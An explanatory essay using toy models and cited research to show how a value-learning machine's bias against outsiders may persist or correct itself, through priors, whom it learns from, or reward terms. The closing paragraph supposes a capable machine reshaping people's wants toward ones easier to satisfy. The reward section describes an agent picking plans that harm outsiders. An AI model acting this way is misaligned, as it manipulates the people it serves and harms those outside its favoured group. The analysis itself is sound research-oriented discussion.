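A designer might accept a biased starting point if the machine were likely to unlearn the bias. That depends on whether the bias is an assumption about people, a rule about whom to learn from, or a term in the reward function. A toy model of each shows why. Their numbers are arbitrary, so the models illustrate how a bias can persist but are not evidence about any real infant or machine.

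In all three, w is the weight given to outsiders' welfare, and insiders' welfare has a weight of 1. If w is 1, both groups matter equally. If w is 0, outsiders don't matter, and if w is negative, harm to outsiders counts as good.

### A biased assumption about people

Suppose that people care equally about insiders and outsiders, so the true w is 1, but a value learner starts out assuming that they want outsiders harmed. It then watches people make choices that affect outsiders, and each choice gives it a rough reading of w. The readings average 1, but single readings vary a lot because people are inconsistent. If the prior and the noise both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the learner's best estimate after n readings, known as the posterior mean, is

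estimate = (m/s² + n × x/σ²) / (1/s² + n/σ²)

where

- m is the prior mean, or what the learner assumed at the start
- s is the prior standard deviation, or how unsure it was
- x is the average of the readings
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise

The estimate is a weighted average of the starting assumption and the evidence, and the evidence gets more weight as readings accumulate. If m is −0.5, s is 0.25, and σ and x are both 1, the formula simplifies to (n − 8)/(n + 16). The estimate reaches 0 after 8 readings and 0.9 after 224. A learner with a broad prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) reaches 0.9 after 9 readings.

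These two learners differ in both their bias and their confidence. Changing one at a time shows which matters more:

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Readings needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 224 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 144 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 14 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the delay comes from the learner's confidence in its starting assumption. A designer who suspects that an assumption is parochial could therefore help a lot just by making the learner less sure of it. Noisier readings also lengthen the delay. If σ were 2 instead of 1, the first learner would need 896 readings.

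If the learner never sees a choice that affects outsiders, its estimate stays at −0.5, however much it learns about how people treat insiders. The bias could even cause this lack of evidence, if a machine that thinks people dislike outsiders keeps the two groups apart.

A machine could look for the missing evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people demonstrating a task pay more attention to some of its features than to others, so their demonstrations reveal little about the neglected ones. It uses targeted explanations to prompt people for further demonstrations of those features. A value learner could similarly ask for examples involving outsiders if its designers had included outsiders' welfare among the features it considers.

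Even when the estimate corrects itself, it only becomes more accurate about people. If people really gave outsiders a weight of 0.2, the learner would settle on 0.2, replacing its initial bias with theirs.

### A bias about whom to learn from

Now suppose that the learner asks people how much outsiders should count. A hundred insiders answer 0.2 and a hundred outsiders answer 1. If everyone's answer counts equally, the average is 0.6. If the learner counts each outsider as a tenth of an insider, it gets

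estimate = (100 × 0.2 + 10 × 1) / (100 + 10) = 0.27

Asking ten times as many people from each group would leave the estimate at 0.27 and make the learner more confident in it. To reach 0.6, the learner would have to hear from ten outsiders for every insider. The discount alone accounts for the difference between 0.27 and 0.6, though this doesn't prove that 0.6 is right.

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, describe a model of how people might acquire moral values that includes a rule of this kind. In their model, how much a person cares about someone else depends on a few general principles:

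concern for someone = sum of the weights on the principles that apply to them + personal attachment to them

The principles include helping family, helping one's group, helping people in general and returning favours. A cousin may qualify for help under several of these, while a stranger from another group qualifies only under the principle of helping people in general, unless they cooperate with the helper. Because each weight applies to a principle rather than a person, a learner can work out how to treat someone it has never met.

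The learner infers other people's weights from their choices, using the same kind of Bayesian reasoning as in the first toy model. It also assumes that group members' weights are scattered around a group average, so what it learns about one member informs its estimates for the others. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) later applied this idea to data from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom self-driving cars should spare. In the 2017 simulations, learners mostly saw their own family and group make choices. They quickly inferred those people's weights, but their estimates for the other group remained much less certain.

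The learner then has to choose values of its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that it tries to match the people it values, by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ (how much it values person i) × (its own weight − person i's weight)²

taken over all people and all principles. Leaving aside the limits they place on the weights, the solution is an average of other people's weights in which each person counts in proportion to how much the learner values them. This is the same calculation that gave 0.27.

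However, the discount in their model isn't fixed, because whom the learner values changes along with its principles. In the toy model, this would mean adopting the average as its own w and then counting outsiders' opinions at that weight. With equally many people in each group,

new w = (0.2 + old w) / (1 + old w)

A learner that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.27, then 0.37, then 0.42, and settles at about 0.45, so the discount partly corrects itself. But a learner that starts at 1, giving everyone an equal say, drops to 0.6. Because outsiders now matter less to it, it listens to them less and drops to 0.5, and it eventually settles at about 0.45 too. If a machine's values determine whom it learns from, starting out impartial is not enough to keep it impartial.

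Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a second way to acquire values, which can break this pattern. People adjust their principles to fit their feelings about individuals, so someone who grows fond of one outsider may come to care more about outsiders in general. The researchers simulated a society of 20 people in two groups who began with parochial values. When a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to a random person, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When people formed attachments mainly to those they met often, mostly members of their own group, the change took about ten generations. If only 5% formed new attachments this way, values hardly changed.

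The change depended on people adjusting their principles. When the researchers switched off this adjustment, new attachments made little or no difference. The same process can also narrow people's values, as when a simulated learner came to hate one outsider and then gave more weight to its own group. These results come from a simulation, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that their particular version of the model is unlikely to be fully correct. Still, the results suggest that a machine needs both data about outsiders and some way for that data to change its principles.

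Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite the harm study as part of their evidence that young children weigh people differently depending on their group. But their model allows negative numbers only for hatred of a particular individual, not for the weights on its principles, so a learner could not start out wanting a whole group harmed. Copying this restriction into a machine would rule out that starting point, which is the most alarming reading of the harm study, but the machine would then misunderstand any community that did want outsiders harmed.

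### A bias in the reward function

In the third toy model, the bias is part of what the agent seeks. Suppose that its reward function is

reward = insiders' welfare − 0.5 × outsiders' welfare

and that it can choose between two plans. One gives insiders +1 and outsiders −3, and scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The other gives both groups +2, and scores 2 − 1 = 1. The agent chooses the first plan, although the second is better for insiders as well as outsiders. Someone who gave both groups equal weight would score the plans at −2 and 4.

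The agent may know exactly what people want and still choose the first plan because, as with Byrnes's envy term, this knowledge doesn't affect its reward. Better knowledge of people might just help it find plans that harm outsiders more.

A reward function that only neglects outsiders causes a different problem. If outsiders have a weight of 0.1, the two plans score 0.7 and 2.2, so the agent chooses the one that benefits everyone. But it would prefer a third plan that gives insiders +3 and outsiders −5, which scores 2.5. The agent will impose a large loss on outsiders for a small gain to insiders, even though it no longer treats harming outsiders as a goal.

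A bias like this changes only if something changes the reward function. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people change theirs through experience. When considering someone's welfare leads to a better result than expected, they give that person more weight, and a worse result leads them to give less. The researchers simulated markets that reward cooperation with strangers and other settings that reward exploiting them, and this was enough to reproduce known links between markets and generosity. A machine that learned this way could lose an inborn bias against outsiders. But it would learn to care about others when doing so served its own purposes, and outsiders with nothing to offer might never gain any weight.

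A learned estimate can also become a reward function, as it does in at least one recent system. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had 300 American adults play a cooking game; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player could pass onions to a partner who had to walk further to get them, but doing so lowered the player's own score. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain people's behaviour. On a scale where having a resource oneself was worth 1, the estimated value of the other player having it was 0.08 for the White group and 0.27 for the Latino group.

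The researchers then gave these values to AI agents as rewards in a new game about donating money. The agent trained on the Latino group donated more. The players in the cooking game didn't know that their partner was always a computer program, and the study did not test whether people helped insiders more than outsiders. It therefore shows that a machine can learn a group's level of generosity, but not whether it can learn the group's bias toward insiders.

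But the same method could copy a parochial bias if the behaviour contained one. Oliveira and colleagues warn that such a system might learn a community's prejudices, as children do, and suggest monitoring what it learns from and what it does. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated learners whose caregivers' feedback trained an internal source of reward. This reward kept the learners from unlearning good behaviour once the caregiver had gone, and presumably it would preserve the caregiver's biases too.

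### Why a learner has to assume something

The standard argument is that designers can't avoid the risk of starting assumptions by building in none, because a value learner can't work without them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, however much of it a machine observes.

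They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants, and the planner, p, represents how they turn wants into actions, including all their mistakes and biases. The machine sees only the result:

behaviour = p(R)

If an AI knows nothing about a person's planner, any reward function can explain any behaviour. Suppose a woman gives a biscuit to an outsider. She may want him to have it and know how to bring that about, or she may want him to go hungry and always do the opposite of what would achieve it. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same actions.

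The second explanation is silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his cards are better because he is playing confidently. These opposite motives lead to the same move. We could usually find out which one she had by watching her on other occasions, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would be relying on many assumptions about people.

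When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't solve the problem. Given any explanation of someone's behaviour, a machine can reverse both the wants and the planner, and the new explanation is about as simple as the old one. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore doesn't establish whether people want outsiders helped or harmed.

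They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is probably more complicated than some absurd ones, such as that people want nothing and just act as they do. Critics object that the simplest way to generate human behaviour might involve roughly the wants and reasoning we recognise in one another, and that a similar argument would stop physicists from using simplicity to find the laws of nature. These objections to the conjecture are reasonable, but they are weaker as an answer to the problem of reversed wants.

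The first toy model assumes that the readings average the true w. Suppose instead that people treat outsiders worse than they would like to, perhaps because they don't know what outsiders need, and the readings average 0.5. The learner will settle on 0.5 and become more and more certain of it. So a biased estimate corrects itself only if the learner is right about how people's behaviour reflects their values.

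*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which mistaken assumptions about behaviour can be tolerated by several common methods of inferring rewards from it, and concludes that designers can't realistically eliminate such mistakes except perhaps in very narrow tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats that methods based only on behaviour need strong assumptions. It also describes earlier methods that used cases with known rewards to learn how rewards lead to behaviour. Those methods replace some guesswork with data, but someone still has to know what the people in those cases wanted.

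People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This is a good argument for giving machines some human assumptions, such as that people usually try to get what they want, but not for copying every assumption people start with. A learner needs to assume some link between behaviour and wants, but it can do so without assuming that anyone wants outsiders harmed.

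Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think that a machine with too little built in would learn slowly and cope badly with new people, while one with too much built in could not represent the variety of human morality. A broad prior over w is one compromise, because it gives the learner a starting point that a few observations can override.

### What the toy model leaves out

The model uses one w for everybody, although people differ in how much they care about others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate a separate number for each individual. In a group of n people, they assume that

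person's reward = own enjoyment + λ × average enjoyment of the others

where λ is 1 for someone who values others' welfare as much as their own, 0 for someone selfish and negative for someone spiteful. They prove that watching people in a single group leaves their motives ambiguous, because the learner can't fully separate what a person enjoys from what they do for the others. Watching the same people in different groups can resolve this, and in the best case three groups are enough. Mixed company may therefore help a value learner even when it already has plenty of data.

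However, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each person's λ is the same towards everyone. Someone who is kind to insiders and spiteful to outsiders breaks this assumption, and the method would need at least two values of λ per person to detect such parochial bias.

The toy model's priors are also guesses, but a designer could measure what people are like. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studied how people divide payoffs between themselves and a stranger. Most gave the stranger's payoff some positive weight but weighted their own about nine times as heavily, and antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates had suggested. Stanley and colleagues offer their results as priors for future models. Measurements of adults are probably a better basis for assumptions about adults than infants' behavior with puppets. But the ratio isn't an estimate of w,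 because it compares strangers with oneself and a stranger is not necessarily an outsider.

Readings of w also depend on relationships, which the toy model ignores. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gave people stories about food and asked what the characters wanted. Readers inferred different desires and costs from the same actions depending on how close the characters were. A learner that ignored this might mistake ordinary politeness for deep concern, or take a favour between close friends as a sign of indifference to everyone else.

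A single number cannot show why people favour insiders either. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not getting flu. A list of how much she values each outcome would not show that the first value depends on the second. Likewise, one person may favour insiders because she made them a promise, and another because he despises everyone else. Both could have a w of 0.2, but they would probably behave differently once the promise had been kept.

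The model also assumes that the learner knows who the insiders are. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make the same assumption about families and groups. If infants inherit a rule for forming an in-group from early experience, the model leaves out the step in which a machine that copied them would acquire its bias.

Finally, the true w stays fixed in the model while the learner studies it, but a capable machine could change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine trying to satisfy human wants may gain by replacing them with ones easier to satisfy. If hostility between groups were easier to satisfy than concern for everyone, the machine's estimate could come to match the true w because people's wants had shifted towards the machine's bias.
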